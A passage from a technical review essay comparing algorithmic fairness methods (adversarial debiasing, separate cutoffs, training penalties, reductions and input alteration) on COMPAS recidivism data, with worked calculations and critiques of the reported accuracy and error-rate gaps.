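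Grari and colleagues re-ran the demographic parity version over ten splits of the data and got an accuracy of 63.9%, compared with 67.5% for a plain network. The method may therefore reduce accuracy more than it appeared to in the 2018 experiment.

### The comparison with other methods

Wadsworth and colleagues conclude that their network removes racial disparities as well as the best earlier methods do. Their comparison table gives accuracies of 65% or 66% for five of those methods and 70% for the adversarial network. A reader could easily take this to mean that adversarial training is 4 or 5 percentage points more accurate than the alternatives.

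The earlier figures all appear in a table by Bechavod and Ligett, who used different data, with 5,278 records and five inputs. They averaged the results for their own methods over five random splits, each holding out 30% of the records for testing. They copied the results for the other three methods from an earlier study, whose researchers had chosen the settings after seeing results on the test data. This gave those three methods an advantage over Bechavod and Ligett's own.

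Since the samples differ, it is fairer to compare each method with the ordinary model from the same study:

| Method | Accuracy before and after | FPR gap before and after (points) | FNR gap before and after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial network | 70% → 70% | 15 → 1 | 27 → 2 |
| Penalty on squared difference between groups | 67.2% → 66.1% | 20 → 2 | 30 → 3 |
| Penalty on absolute difference between groups | 67.2% → 65.4% | 20 → 2 | 30 → 4 |
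| Constraint during training | 66.8% → 66.1% | 18 → 3 | 30 → 11 |
| Heavier penalties for one group's errors | 66.8% → 66.0% | 18 → 1 | 30 → 9 |
| Separate cutoffs by race | 66.8% → 64.5% | 18 → 1 | 30 → 1 |

The network trained without an adversary was already about 3 points more accurate than the ordinary logistic regressions, which accounts for most of the apparent lead in accuracy. This difference may come from the network's greater flexibility, its additional inputs or its different records. If the base rate in its sample was closer to one third, the network could more easily have reached a higher accuracy by flagging fewer people.

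The adversarial network still looks good when each method is compared with its own starting point. It had no visible loss of accuracy, while the other methods lost between 0.7 and 2.3 points. But with 2,213 people, the standard error of the accuracy is about 1 point, so a single split cannot reliably separate methods whose accuracy losses differ by so little. The comparison also leaves out Bechavod and Ligett's strongest result. They adjusted the flags of their penalised model after training, which reduced both gaps to 1 point and lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, to 65.9%. On this evidence, the adversarial network is competitive with simpler methods but not clearly better.

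### Joe and Bob

Wadsworth and colleagues end their paper with two defendants, whom they call Joe and Bob. Joe is a 55-year-old Black man who had one prior offence and two charges before he was scored. COMPAS gave him an 8, while the adversarial network estimated his risk at 5%. He was not charged again. Bob is a 27-year-old White man with 13 prior offences and 24 charges. COMPAS gave him a 5, while the network estimated his risk at 84%. He was later charged six times, including for aggravated battery. Wadsworth and colleagues suggest that closer supervision under their model might have changed what happened to Bob.

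The two cases show that the tools can disagree sharply about the same person and that COMPAS scores can be hard to explain from a person's record, but they can't show which tool is better. At 70% accuracy, the adversarial network was wrong about roughly 660 people in the test set, and a defender of COMPAS could almost certainly find two of them that COMPAS got right. Bob's COMPAS score is not an error by the usual standard, since a 5 counts as a flag.

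The cases are also weak evidence of the adversary's effect. Almost any model that relies on age and criminal history, as the plain network did, would rate Joe, a 55-year-old with one prior offence, as low risk and Bob, a 27-year-old with 13, as high risk. Wadsworth and colleagues do not report the plain network's predictions for either man. If that network also rated Joe low and Bob high, the adversary did not cause the corrections.

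## Later adversarial models tested on the same records

The 2018 result came from a single split of the records, so it could not show how reliably an adversary closes the gap or how much accuracy is usually lost. A year later, Grari and colleagues compared several adversarial methods over ten random splits. They also adapted adversarial debiasing to decision trees, which often predict better than neural networks on tabular data such as court records.

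### An adversary for decision trees

A decision tree sorts people with yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone has more than three prior arrests, and gives everyone in the same final group the same risk score. Adversarial training normally changes a model's weights in tiny steps, but a tree has no such weights, and the cutoff in a question like this one has to jump from three arrests to four.

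Gradient boosting gets around this by building a score from many small trees, each of which corrects the total so far. The model converts a person's running total, F, into a probability of rearrest, p = 1/(1 + e^−F). Each round starts from the *residual*, r = −∂*L*_y/∂F, which gives the direction to move the person's total to lower the loss. For the logarithmic loss, r is y − p, where y is 1 for a person with a new arrest and 0 for anyone else. If the model gives someone a 60% risk and an arrest follows, r is 0.4. The next tree learns to predict these residuals from people's records, and the model adds a fraction of that tree's output to F.

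Boosting therefore needs to know only how the loss changes with the score, and an adversary's loss can supply a residual too. The adversary of Grari and colleagues is a neural network that receives p, plus the true outcome if the goal is equalized odds. Its residual, t = −∂*L*_d/∂F, is positive for a person whose race would become easier to guess if the score rose. The next tree then learns the combined residual

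u = r − λt,

where λ is the adversary weight. Suppose that t is 0.5 for the person with a residual of 0.4. With λ = 0.2, u is 0.3, so the next tree still aims to raise the score, but by less. With λ = 1, u is −0.1, and the tree aims to lower the score even though the person was rearrested. After each tree, the adversary trains on the new scores.

### Several methods on the same splits

Grari and colleagues used 6,967 people from the two-year data, with 80% for training and 20% for testing in each split. They compared White defendants with everyone else, which makes the problem easier because the two groups' rearrest rates are closer. In ProPublica's counts, 36% of the defendants who were neither Black nor White were rearrested. Combining them with Black defendants gives a rearrest rate of 48%, 9 points above the White rate, compared with 12 points for Black defendants alone.

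Each method was trained twice, once for equalized odds and once for demographic parity. The target for equalized odds was error-rate gaps below 3 percentage points. The target for demographic parity was to flag one group at 90% of the other group's rate. That ratio was 61% for ordinary boosted trees and 71% for an ordinary neural network.

| Model | Accuracy, equalized odds | FPR gap (points) | FNR gap (points) | Accuracy, demographic parity |
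|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 67.5% | 9 | 15 | 67.5% |
| Network, method of Wadsworth and colleagues | 65.4% | 2 | 3 | 63.9% |
| Network, method of Zhang and colleagues | 64.9% | 3 | 2 | 64.1% |
| Ordinary trees | 69.1% | 12 | 20 | 69.1% |
| Adversarial trees | 66.2% | 1 | 2 | 64.5% |
| Adversarial trees, one-unit adversary | 65.1% | 3 | 12 | 61.8% |

(The two ordinary models have no fairness goal, so their accuracy is the same in both columns.)

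These results support the main finding of 2018, that an adversary can nearly close both error gaps, but they also show a loss of accuracy that the earlier experiment did not detect. Training for equalized odds lowered accuracy by 2.1 to 2.6 points for the networks and 2.9 points for the trees. Training for demographic parity lowered it more, by 3.4 to 4.6 points, as one would expect when base rates differ.

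The adversarial trees were the most accurate of the debiased models, but their lead is small. Ordinary trees were 1.6 points more accurate than the ordinary network, while adversarial trees were 0.8 points ahead of the better adversarial network on equalized odds. The trees lost about half of their advantage, perhaps because some of the extra patterns they find also reveal race. In a test set of about 1,400 people, 0.8 points is about 11 people, and the tables have no error bars.

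Differences between gaps of 1, 2 and 3 points are also uninformative. With test sets this small, a model whose true error rates were equal for both groups would still show gaps of about 3 points in a typical split.

For the row on Wadsworth and colleagues' method, Grari and colleagues used code from another group's public repository, fairness-in-ml, and chose their own settings. The row therefore shows results for the general design, an adversary on the output with no projection term, and not for the 2018 network. They took the code for the method of Zhang and colleagues from AI Fairness 360, IBM's fairness toolkit.

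Zhang and Ramesh (2020), in *Learning Fairness-aware Relational Structures*, ran the IBM version on COMPAS data with five-fold cross-validation, which tests on each fifth of the records in turn. The two error gaps were 5.4 and 3.1 points, compared with 22.6 and 22.9 for COMPAS. The adversarial model and COMPAS both had an AUC of about 0.65, but Zhang and Ramesh calculated the COMPAS figure after reducing its score to a yes-or-no flag. The full ten-point scale reaches about 0.70, so the adversarial model may rank defendants less well than COMPAS does.

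### One adversary for each outcome

The weakest result in the comparison by Grari and colleagues is instructive. When the adversary was a single logistic unit, the FPR gap shrank to 3 points, but the FNR gap stayed at 12. They attribute this to the unit's limited capacity. A more specific explanation is that such a unit calculates the log-odds of race as

a + b × p + c × y,

with the same slope b for people who were rearrested and people who were not. Scores could run higher for one race among people with no new arrest and lower for that race among people with one. The two tendencies would cancel out, leaving b near zero and the adversary with nothing to penalise.

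Zhao and colleagues prevent this cancellation by training two adversaries on the network's hidden layer, one using only people who were not rearrested and the other using only people who were. If the hidden layer has the same distribution for both races within each outcome, any flag computed from it satisfies equalized odds.

Their second change concerns the *balanced error rate*, which is the FPR plus the FNR. An ordinary loss counts every person equally, so the more common outcome dominates. In census data where only a quarter of people are high earners, a model can do well by predicting low earnings for almost everyone. The balanced error rate gives both outcomes equal weight, but it changes in jumps, so they train with a logarithmic loss instead and divide each person's loss by the share of people with the same outcome.

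Balancing matters less for recidivism, since 47% of the people in their COMPAS data were rearrested, but it has a useful side effect. Zhao and colleagues show that under equalized odds

difference in overall error rates = (difference in base rates) × |FPR − FNR|.

If both groups had an FPR of 25% and an FNR of 45%, a 12.9-point difference in base rates would make their overall error rates differ by 2.6 points. Balancing tends to bring the FPR and FNR closer together, which also narrows the difference in overall error rates.

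The base rates in their data are 40.0% for the group they label white and 52.9% for the group they label black. However, their 6,172 records match the number of people of all races in ProPublica's regression, and Flores and colleagues counted only 5,278 Black and White defendants in the published files. So the "white" group probably includes everyone who is not Black. Grari and colleagues instead compared White defendants with everyone else, so the two studies measure different gaps.

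Zhao and colleagues present their COMPAS results only as curves. All the fair methods lost accuracy as the adversary weight rose from 0.1 to 10, and theirs lost the least. The other methods included LAFTR, by Madras and colleagues, which uses a single adversary for both outcomes. On census data, LAFTR reduced the equalized-odds gap less than a version with two adversaries did. Zhao and colleagues credit both the separate adversaries and their logarithmic loss, where LAFTR uses absolute error.

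### Where the lost accuracy goes

A theorem by Zhao and Gordon seems at first to explain why fairness costs accuracy. Let p be a group's base rate and q the share of the group that the tool flags. The two shares can differ only because of errors, so the group's overall error rate is at least |q − p|. Adding this up for groups A and B gives

error rate of A + error rate of B ≥ |p_A − p_B| − |q_A − q_B|.

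The published version replaces the last term with the distance between the two groups' hidden layers, which is at least as large. Under demographic parity, the last term is zero, so the minimum is the difference in base rates, as described earlier. That difference is 12.9 points in Zhao and colleagues' data.

A model with 65% accuracy in each group has error rates that add up to 70 points, so the theorem does not rule out demographic parity at the same accuracy. The theorem therefore does not explain the 3 to 5 points of accuracy lost in the comparison by Grari and colleagues.

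Their invented car insurance example suggests a better explanation. Whether a driver makes a claim depends on aggressiveness and inattention, neither of which differs between men and women. The base rates are therefore equal and the bound is zero. But the model has no direct measure of aggressiveness. Its best proxy is the car's colour, which is also linked to the driver's sex. An ordinary model predicted claims for one sex at 67% of the rate for the other. Raising this ratio by 29 points lowered accuracy by 10 points, because the fair model largely stopped using colour.

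Prior arrests in Broward County predict rearrest but also carry information about race, so they may act like the colour of the car in this example. If they do, inputs that predict rearrest without revealing race would reduce the loss of accuracy more than a better adversary would.

### Allowing for the seriousness of the charge

Demographic parity penalises every difference in the rates at which groups are flagged, including differences some people consider justified. *Algorithmic Decision Making with Conditional Fairness* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) lets the user name "fair variables" that may legitimately affect the score. It requires equal rates only among people with the same values of those variables, so P(Ŷ = 1 | F = f, G) must not depend on the group G, where F now stands for the fair variables. This condition is the same as demographic parity if there are no fair variables, and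 the same as equalized odds if the fair variable is the true outcome.

For the COMPAS data, Xu and colleagues chose the degree of the charge, felony or misdemeanor. Their adversary sees the hidden layer and the charge degree. To keep the charge degree alone from helping the adversary predict a defendant's group, they weight each person by the other group's share of people with the same charge degree. If 60% of the people charged with felonies belonged to group A, each of them would get a weight of 0.4, and everyone else charged with a felony would get a weight of 0.6. Both groups would then have the same total weight.

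Over five runs on the COMPAS data, their method kept more accuracy on average than a version of LAFTR adapted to the same goal. Both methods could reach about the same level of fairness. These results also appear only as curves.

The value of the condition depends on whether the charge is a legitimate basis for a higher score. If prosecutors are more likely to charge Black defendants with felonies for the same conduct, the model's scores can reflect that difference and still satisfy the condition. Xu and colleagues leave the choice of fair variables to the people who make or inspect the decisions.

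### Why results vary from run to run

The largest test of adversarial methods found less favourable results than the individual papers did. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB* (Fair Fairness Benchmark), ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, using the same data preparation for every method. For most methods, a heavier fairness penalty reliably narrowed the gap between groups. The exception was adversarial debiasing, whose results were scattered and did not shift in any consistent direction when the adversary weight changed.

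These charts pool several datasets, so they do not show how the method performed on COMPAS data alone. LAFTR, which also uses an adversary, had the most stable fairness results during training of all the methods tested, so the problem does not affect every adversarial method. Short training may partly explain it, since Han and colleagues trained each model for 150 steps, while Zhang and colleagues increased the adversary weight over 10,000 steps in their census experiment.

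On COMPAS data, gaps are hard to measure even without an adversary. For an ordinary network, Han and colleagues report an equalized-odds gap by race of 29.0 points, plus or minus 6.7, over ten runs with different splits and starting weights. This figure seems to be the sum of the FNR and FPR gaps. They report an FNR gap of 20.1 points, which would leave about 9 points for the FPR. Gaps of that size are consistent with the 16.8-point difference they found in the shares flagged, and similar to the 12 and 20 points that Grari and colleagues found for ordinary trees.

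Much of the variation may come from the small number of defendants. If each test set held a fifth of the records, chance differences in which defendants it included would make the sum of the two gaps vary by about 6 points, even if training always produced the same model.

Training adds instability of its own. In ordinary training, every step aims to reduce one loss. In adversarial training, each model's improvement undoes some of the other's, and the two can circle without settling. A simplified case shows this. Let x be the amount by which scores run higher for Black defendants, and let z be the weight that the adversary puts on a high score as a sign that someone is Black. Suppose that the adversary's success is x × z. The adversary then gains by moving z in the direction of x, and the predictor gains by moving x against z. With steps of size η, one round gives

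x_new = x − ηz and z_new = z + ηx,

and therefore

x_new² + z_new² = (1 + η²)(x² + z²).

The balance point is x = z = 0, where the score has no link to race and the adversary does not use the score. But each round moves the two models slightly further from that point. With η = 0.1, the distance grows by 64% in 100 rounds. x also swings between positive and negative, so the gap depends on when training stops.

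Real training also rewards accuracy, which can damp these swings. Smaller steps still help because the growth in the formula depends on η². Han and colleagues got more stable fairness results by shrinking the steps during training and stopping once the steps were very small.

The relative learning speed of the two models also matters. Grari and colleagues found that if the trees learn too quickly, their early scores can become so closely tied to race that the adversary cannot correct them later. They therefore trained the adversary first on the scores of an ordinary model, then updated it several times for every new tree. In Xu and colleagues' model, the gradients could become too small to learn from because the adversary's output passes through an S-shaped function that is almost flat at both ends. They made training converge much more easily by replacing absolute error with squared error.

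An adversary may fail to reduce the gaps if such problems go unsolved. In the *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* experiments on census data, the adversarial model left a gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points between men and women in the share predicted to be high earners, and an equalized-odds gap of 14.2 ± 8.6 points. Han and colleagues' ordinary network, also tested on census data, had gaps of 16.7 and 14.2 points. The two studies prepared the data separately, but the similarity suggests that the adversary did not help on average. Zhang and colleagues had reduced both error gaps on census data to about 1 point with a similar method, so the results depend heavily on careful tuning.

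### Whether a new adversary could still find race

Information about race can remain in a model's output even when the adversary fails to detect it during training, as Elazar and Goldberg showed with Twitter messages. A stricter test is to freeze the finished model and train a new adversary on its output. Neither Grari and colleagues nor Zhao and colleagues report this test for their COMPAS models.

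Mashaido and Moh Tangongho (2021), in *A Tale of Fairness Revisited*, report how well the adversary used in training could predict race. After standard adversarial training on COMPAS data, its AUC was 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing, and the ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions was 83%. When they tried a training procedure from Celis and Keswani without the projection term, the adversary's AUC fell to 0.44, which they describe as a massive improvement in fairness.

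That conclusion is mistaken. An adversary with an AUC of 0.44 is wrong more often than chance, so reversing its guesses would give an AUC of 0.56. The score still contained about as much information about race as before. The swings in the simplified case above could produce this result if the predictor had moved past the balance point and the adversary had not yet adjusted.

Their accuracy figures, 83.9% without the projection and 88.1% with it, are not comparable with those of other studies. They gave each distinct value in the records its own column, which produced 42,671 columns for 15,201 rows. A network with that many inputs can memorise individuals. ProPublica's pretrial sample contained only 11,757 people, so some probably appear in more than one row. If the same person was in both the training and test data, memorising would inflate the measured accuracy.

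Madras and colleagues proved that the gap between the shares of each group flagged sets a minimum for how accurately the best new adversary could guess race. That gap was 5.1 percentage points for the adversarial model Zhang and Ramesh tested, so guessing race from the flag alone would be right for an average of 52.6% of each group, compared with 63.2% for COMPAS. An adversary that saw the full score might do better.

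Testing with a new adversary matters most for methods such as those of Zhao and colleagues and Madras and colleagues, if other people will reuse the hidden layer to make new predictions.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies mostly use adversarial debiasing as a standard baseline for newer methods. *General Post-Processing Framework for Fairness Adjustment of Machine Learning Models* (2025) contains the most heavily repeated test on COMPAS data, using five-fold cross-validation with 50 random seeds. Accuracy was 66.3% for the ordinary model and 65.9% with adversarial debiasing, each with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.05 points. A correction applied after training did equally well.

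A loss of 0.4 points is much smaller than the loss of 3.4 points or more that Grari and colleagues found for demographic parity. The models had a similar goal, which was to give both groups favourable predictions at the same rate. This is demographic parity, although the 2025 paper calls it equalized odds. One possible reason for the difference is the choice of protected attribute, which the results table does not name. If it was sex, a smaller loss would be unsurprising, because Han and colleagues found smaller gaps by sex than by race in the COMPAS data. The confidence interval is narrower than it should be for predictions about new defendants, because all 250 tests reuse the same records.

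In *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight conventional fairness methods, including adversarial debiasing, with eight that describe each person in words and ask a large language model for a prediction. The six tasks included predicting recidivism with race as the protected attribute. On average, the conventional methods scored 48% to 60% better on the fairness measures, and their accuracy was 11% higher. Stronger models did not reverse the result, but most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so the study is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

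Li and colleagues also explain that earlier studies of language models looked more promising because they used test sets with equal numbers of people from each group and with each outcome. Testing the language models on such data improved their fairness scores by 36% to 138%. A balanced test set gives both groups the same base rate, which removes one of the main causes of unequal flagging. Courts cannot balance their defendants this way, so a small gap on balanced data is weak evidence of a small gap in practice.

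Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, studied who gains and who loses when a gap closes. They tested eight methods, again including adversarial debiasing, on 44 tasks, each a combination of dataset, protected attribute and type of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group received many more favourable predictions in 38% to 84% of tasks, and the advantaged group received many fewer in 31% to 63%. The methods that narrowed the gaps most also tended to cause the largest drop in favourable predictions for the advantaged group.

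In the COMPAS tasks, a favourable prediction means no flag, so the general pattern would mean fewer flags for Black defendants and more for White defendants, including some who would not be rearrested. Chen and colleagues worry that people will resist fairness measures that make one group worse off. They therefore tried applying the best of the newer methods only to the disadvantaged group and leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. This kept the disadvantaged group's gains without making the other group worse off, and the overall share of favourable predictions was on average only 0.01 higher than when they applied the method to everyone. For a risk score, however, the defendant's race would determine which model is used. Adversarial debiasing avoids this because it needs race data only during training.

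## Closing the gap without an adversary

Besides using adversarial training, a developer can equalize error rates by adjusting a score after training, adding a penalty or limit to ordinary training, or altering the inputs. Some of these methods require an official to know a defendant's race when using the score, which matters in American law.

### Different cutoffs for different groups

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* and showed how to achieve it without retraining a model. The simplest version of their method randomly changes some of the model's flags, with a probability that depends only on the person's group and current flag.

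ProPublica's counts show what this would do to COMPAS. Removing flags from Black defendants at random lowers their false positive rate and raises their false negative rate, and adding flags to White defendants does the reverse. Let *u* be the share of flagged Black defendants who lose their flag and *v* the share of unflagged White defendants who gain one. Equal FPRs and equal TPRs then require

0.448(1 − *u*) = 0.235 + 0.765*v*

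0.720(1 − *u*) = 0.523 + 0.477*v*

The solution is *u* = 14.5% and *v* = 19.4%, which gives both groups an FPR and an FNR of about 38%. This is also the most accurate way to equalize both rates if the court has only the flags.

| | People affected | Later rearrested | Not rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants who lose a flag | 316 | 199 | 117 |
| White defendants who gain a flag | 311 | 90 | 221 |

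The change corrects 207 errors and creates 420, so accuracy falls from 65.1% to 61.6%. The positive predictive value stays at 63% for Black defendants, because the method removes their flags at random, but it drops from 59% to 51% for White defendants.

Much of this loss comes from ignoring the score behind the flag. A court with the full score can use a different cutoff for each group, and choose at random between two cutoffs where no single one gives the right rates. The error rates that Flores and colleagues published for cutoffs of 5 and 8 allow a rough calculation. Suppose the court keeps every flag on Black defendants who score 8 or more, keeps 43% of the flags on those who score 5 to 7, and flags 5% of White defendants with low scores. Both groups then have an FPR of 26% and an FNR of 47%. In ProPublica's sample, this lowers accuracy by about 2 points, compared with 3.6 points for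 changing flags at random. The loss would probably be smaller if the court chose the extra White defendants to flag from those who score 4.

A fixed cutoff for each group is enough to equalize one of the two error rates. Equalizing both usually requires some randomness, because the achievable combinations of FPR and TPR differ between groups. Hardt and colleagues show that the best fair rule can perform no better than the score does on the group it predicts worst. They consider this an advantage because it gives the developer a reason to improve predictions for that group.

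Randomness also means that equal rates for groups don't give individuals equal chances. *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds* (2023) develops this objection. In the calculation from ProPublica's counts, a White defendant with a low score has a 19% chance of being flagged, while a Black defendant with the same score has no chance of it. Bechavod and Ligett note that some people may find it distasteful to deliberately make predictions worse for some individuals.

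They also give an example, adapted from earlier work, in which adjusting a finished prediction fails completely. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time and another input matches it 80% of the time, so the most accurate yes-or-no prediction copies the group. Once the adjustment removes the information about group, the prediction is no better than chance. A model trained to be fair would use the other input and be right 80% of the time. But the example counts more against adjusting yes-or-no predictions than against adjusting scores, because a good probability estimate would take account of both inputs, and a separate cutoff for each group would then recover the 80% rule.

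The accuracy lost to the adjustment on COMPAS data varies between studies. In Bechavod and Ligett's comparison, separate cutoffs lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Arévalo and Oliva (2026), in *CAFP*, tested an equalized-odds adjustment on three kinds of model and found losses of 3.8 to 4.6 points. They describe it as moving decision thresholds, but the loss is closer to what randomly changing flags would produce. For logistic regression, the average of the FPR and TPR gaps fell from 20 points to almost zero when averaged over repeated tests. It varied between tests with a standard deviation of 5 points, so a typical single test still had an average gap of about 4 points in favour of one group or the other.

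### Penalties and limits during training

A developer who wants equal error rates could simply forbid training from producing a gap above some limit. But error rates, like flags, give training no gradient to follow. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2016), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, replace the count of errors with a measure of how bad each error is. Write *d* for a person's distance above the cutoff, negative for anyone below it. For false positives, they define

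g = min(0, −*d*) for people with no new arrest, and g = 0 for everyone else.

The quantity g is zero for a person correctly left unflagged. For a person wrongly flagged, its size grows with their distance above the cutoff. Training must keep the covariance between g and race close to zero.

Zero covariance is only a stand-in for equal FPRs. A few false positives far above the cutoff in one group can balance many just above it in the other. The covariance also compares averages over everyone in each group, including people who were rearrested and so can't be false positives. In ProPublica's counts, 49% of Black defendants and 61% of White defendants had no new arrest. With zero covariance, the average among people with no new arrest could therefore be 1.25 times as large for Black defendants. This may partly explain why the method left an 11-point FNR gap on COMPAS data.

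Bechavod and Ligett use a penalty instead of a limit. Let x̄ be the average inputs of Black defendants with no new arrest minus those of White defendants with no new arrest. In a logistic regression with weights θ, the difference between the two groups' average log-odds is θ · x̄. They add *c*(θ · x̄)² to the training loss, or *c*|θ · x̄| in the other version, and a matching term for people with a new arrest.

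For example, suppose that, on average, Black defendants with no new arrest have one more prior offence and are four years younger than White defendants with no new arrest. If each prior offence adds 0.2 to the log-odds and each year of age subtracts 0.05, their average log-odds are 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 higher. Training can shrink this gap by reducing either weight. The penalty compares only averages, so it would miss a difference in spread that an adversary could learn to detect. But the training problem is convex, so repeated runs on the same data should give essentially the same predictions.

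Bechavod and Ligett's model includes race as one of its five inputs. In the example above, a weight of −0.4 on being Black would cancel the whole difference without changing the other weights, which is equivalent to giving Black defendants a higher cutoff. Their COMPAS results therefore don't show how well the penalty works without race as an input.

They also tried to close only the FPR gap, which started at 20 points in their own ordinary model, alongside an FNR gap of 30 points:

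| Method | Accuracy | FPR gap (points) | FNR gap (points) | Accuracy when closing both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on squared difference | 66.4% | 2 | 9 | 66.1% |
| Penalty on absolute difference | 66.0% | 1 | 4 | 65.4% |
| Covariance limit of Zafar and colleagues | 66.0% | 6 | 14 | 66.1% |
| Separate cutoffs by race | 65.9% | 2 | 8 | 64.5% |

Every method also removed at least half of the FNR gap, although each targeted only the FPR gap. Lowering Black defendants' scores relative to White defendants' narrows both gaps. With separate cutoffs, closing the rest of the FNR gap reduced accuracy by 1.4 points.

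### Turning fairness into the price of an error

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that works with almost any existing learning algorithm without changing its internals. The method adjusts how heavily each mistake counts in training and retrains the model until the groups' error rates are close enough.

Suppose the rule is that the Black FPR may not exceed the overall FPR, and λ is the price of breaking it. The model then has to minimise

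error rate + λ × (Black FPR − overall FPR).

A false positive for a Black defendant raises both the Black FPR and the overall FPR, while one for a White defendant raises only the overall FPR, which the formula subtracts. With ProPublica's counts and λ = 0.1, a false positive for a Black defendant has the weight of 1.16 ordinary errors, and one for a White defendant has the weight of 0.81. If λ rises above 0.53, the weight for White defendants becomes negative, and the algorithm trains on White defendants with no new arrest as if they had been rearrested.

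The full method goes through these steps:

1. Train a model with the current costs.
2. Measure how far each group's error rates are from the overall rates.
3. Raise the price of any limit the model breaks, and lower the price where it has room to spare.
4. Retrain with the new costs, and repeat until neither the model nor the prices can gain much by changing.

The method produces a collection of models and picks one at random for each decision. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, on the training data, this mixture's error rate is close to the lowest possible under the limits. Training uses race to set the costs, but the models don't need it as an input.

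Like adversarial training, this method is a contest between two players, but the opponent has only one number for each limit instead of a whole network. It can limit only the gaps that the developer names. The developer sets the limit directly. According to *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness tools, the gap between two groups can be up to twice the chosen limit, because each group may differ from the overall rate by that amount, in opposite directions. An adversary weight of 1 doesn't correspond to a particular gap, so the developer has to try it to learn its effect.

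The random choice of model is a drawback in court, since two defendants with identical records can receive different flags. A variant that searches over a grid of penalty weights produces a single model instead. In *FairGBM*, Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022) also criticise the random mixture for giving only yes-or-no answers. An agency with 500 places in a supervision programme needs a ranking to decide who gets them. Their method builds the limits into boosted trees, much as Grari and colleagues built in an adversary. It replaces each jump in the error count with a smooth curve, which for a false positive is ln(1 + e^F), where F is the person's running total. They did not test it on COMPAS data. A 2026 study, described in the next section, ran the reductions method on COMPAS records.

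### Altering the inputs

Another approach is to remove information about race from the records before a model uses them. Kristian Lum and James Johndrow proposed such a method in 2016 and applied it to predicting rearrest. In its simplest form, it replaces a person's number of prior offences with their rank within their own racial group. If four priors put a Black defendant at the 70th percentile of Black defendants, and two priors put a White defendant at the 70th percentile of White defendants, both receive the same value. Several inputs together can still reveal race even when each has the same distribution in both groups, so the method adjusts the inputs one at a time, each for race and for the inputs already adjusted.

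Any model trained on the altered records should satisfy demographic parity, since its inputs contain no information about race. Lum and Johndrow reported little loss of accuracy. But satisfying demographic parity does not guarantee equalized odds, and a new defendant's record can't be converted without using that person's race. If a Black and a White defendant each had two priors, the model would receive different values for them.

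### Two corrections from 2026

Arévalo and Oliva propose a correction for models that use race as an input. It asks the model for two predictions, one with the person's race set to Black and one with it set to White, and averages them:

new score = ½ [f(x, Black) + f(x, White)]

where x stands for the other inputs. Two people who differ only in race then get the same score. This removes the direct use of race and leaves the other inputs as they were. On COMPAS data, it left accuracy almost unchanged for logistic regression but closed only part of the gap:

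| Model | Average gap in FPR and TPR, before (points) | After (points) | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20 | 13 | 66.6% | 66.5% |
| Random forest | 15 | 10 | 66.2% | 65.5% |
| Boosted trees | 15 | 11 | 66.2% | 65.6% |

Between 64% and 73% of the gap remained, presumably because inputs such as prior arrests also carry information about race. The correction wouldn't change COMPAS scores, because COMPAS doesn't use race and the two predictions being averaged would be identical. The paper also gives a formula for the largest gap that can remain after averaging, which yields zero for any model that ignores race. COMPAS is such a model and has gaps of about 20 points, so the formula can't be right.

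In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) corrects a different fault, the mismatch between a group's average predicted risk and its recorded rearrest rate. He divides each COMPAS score by 10 and treats the result as a probability of rearrest. He then uses a regression on 1,000 defendants to estimate an adjustment for each of five overlapping groups: Black, White and Hispanic defendants, men, and women. A Black woman's score changes by the sum of the adjustments for Black defendants and for women. After adjustment, the average prediction for each of the five groups is close to its recorded rearrest rate, but this does not guarantee the same for Black women.

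This correction addresses Northpointe's side of the dispute more than ProPublica's. Once every group's average score equals its base rate, the scores generally can't also meet Kleinberg and colleagues' balance conditions. The correction could still help reduce the disparity between women and men, since COMPAS overstates women's risk compared with men's.

It also reproduces any error in the recorded rates. The 6,787 records are consistent with ProPublica's uncorrected file, in which the rearrest rates for Black and White defendants are 8 or 9 percentage points too high. Scores adjusted to match those rates would be too high by about the same amount.

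### The largest comparison

Many comparisons, including the one by Wadsworth and colleagues, are flawed because the methods started from different models. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) designed a test to avoid this. The test favours an adjustment that Hardt had helped invent.

Cruz and Hardt take a model trained under a fairness limit and choose the cutoff for each group that makes its predictions most accurate, ignoring fairness. This step, which they call "unprocessing", shows how accurate the model's scores could be without the limit, so that models trained with and without one can be compared on the same basis. They then pick the most accurate model and adjust its cutoffs to reach each level of fairness, from no limit to equal error rates.

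They trained 11,000 models on six datasets from American surveys, predicting outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. The main comparisons used race as the protected attribute. In every case, adjusting the cutoffs of the single most accurate model matched or beat all the other methods, within the margin of error. The reductions method and FairGBM did best among the rest, though the reductions method took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. Two methods that alter the inputs generally lost too much accuracy for the fairness they gained.

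A theorem by Hardt and colleagues gives a reason to expect this. If a score is the best possible estimate of each person's risk, given race and the other inputs, then some adjustment of it is the best possible fair rule. If the score is only slightly worse than the best estimate, the adjusted rule is only slightly worse than the best fair rule. Boosted trees trained on a million survey records probably come close to the best estimate.

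The result is less certain to hold for COMPAS. Cruz and Hardt left COMPAS out because of faults in how the data were gathered, and they tested no adversarial method. Their main datasets have between 0.6 and 2.3 million rows, whereas the Broward County file has about 6,000 Black and White defendants. With so few people, a model's scores are further from the best possible estimate, and the right cutoffs are harder to find.

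Bechavod and Ligett's COMPAS results weakly suggest the opposite, since adjusting the flags of their penalised model reduced accuracy by 1 point less than using separate cutoffs alone. But the two methods started from different ordinary models, and a 1-point difference is within the margin of error for test sets of about 1,600 people. The unprocessing test would also show whether an adversarial network had learned better scores than an ordinary model or had only moved the cutoffs indirectly.

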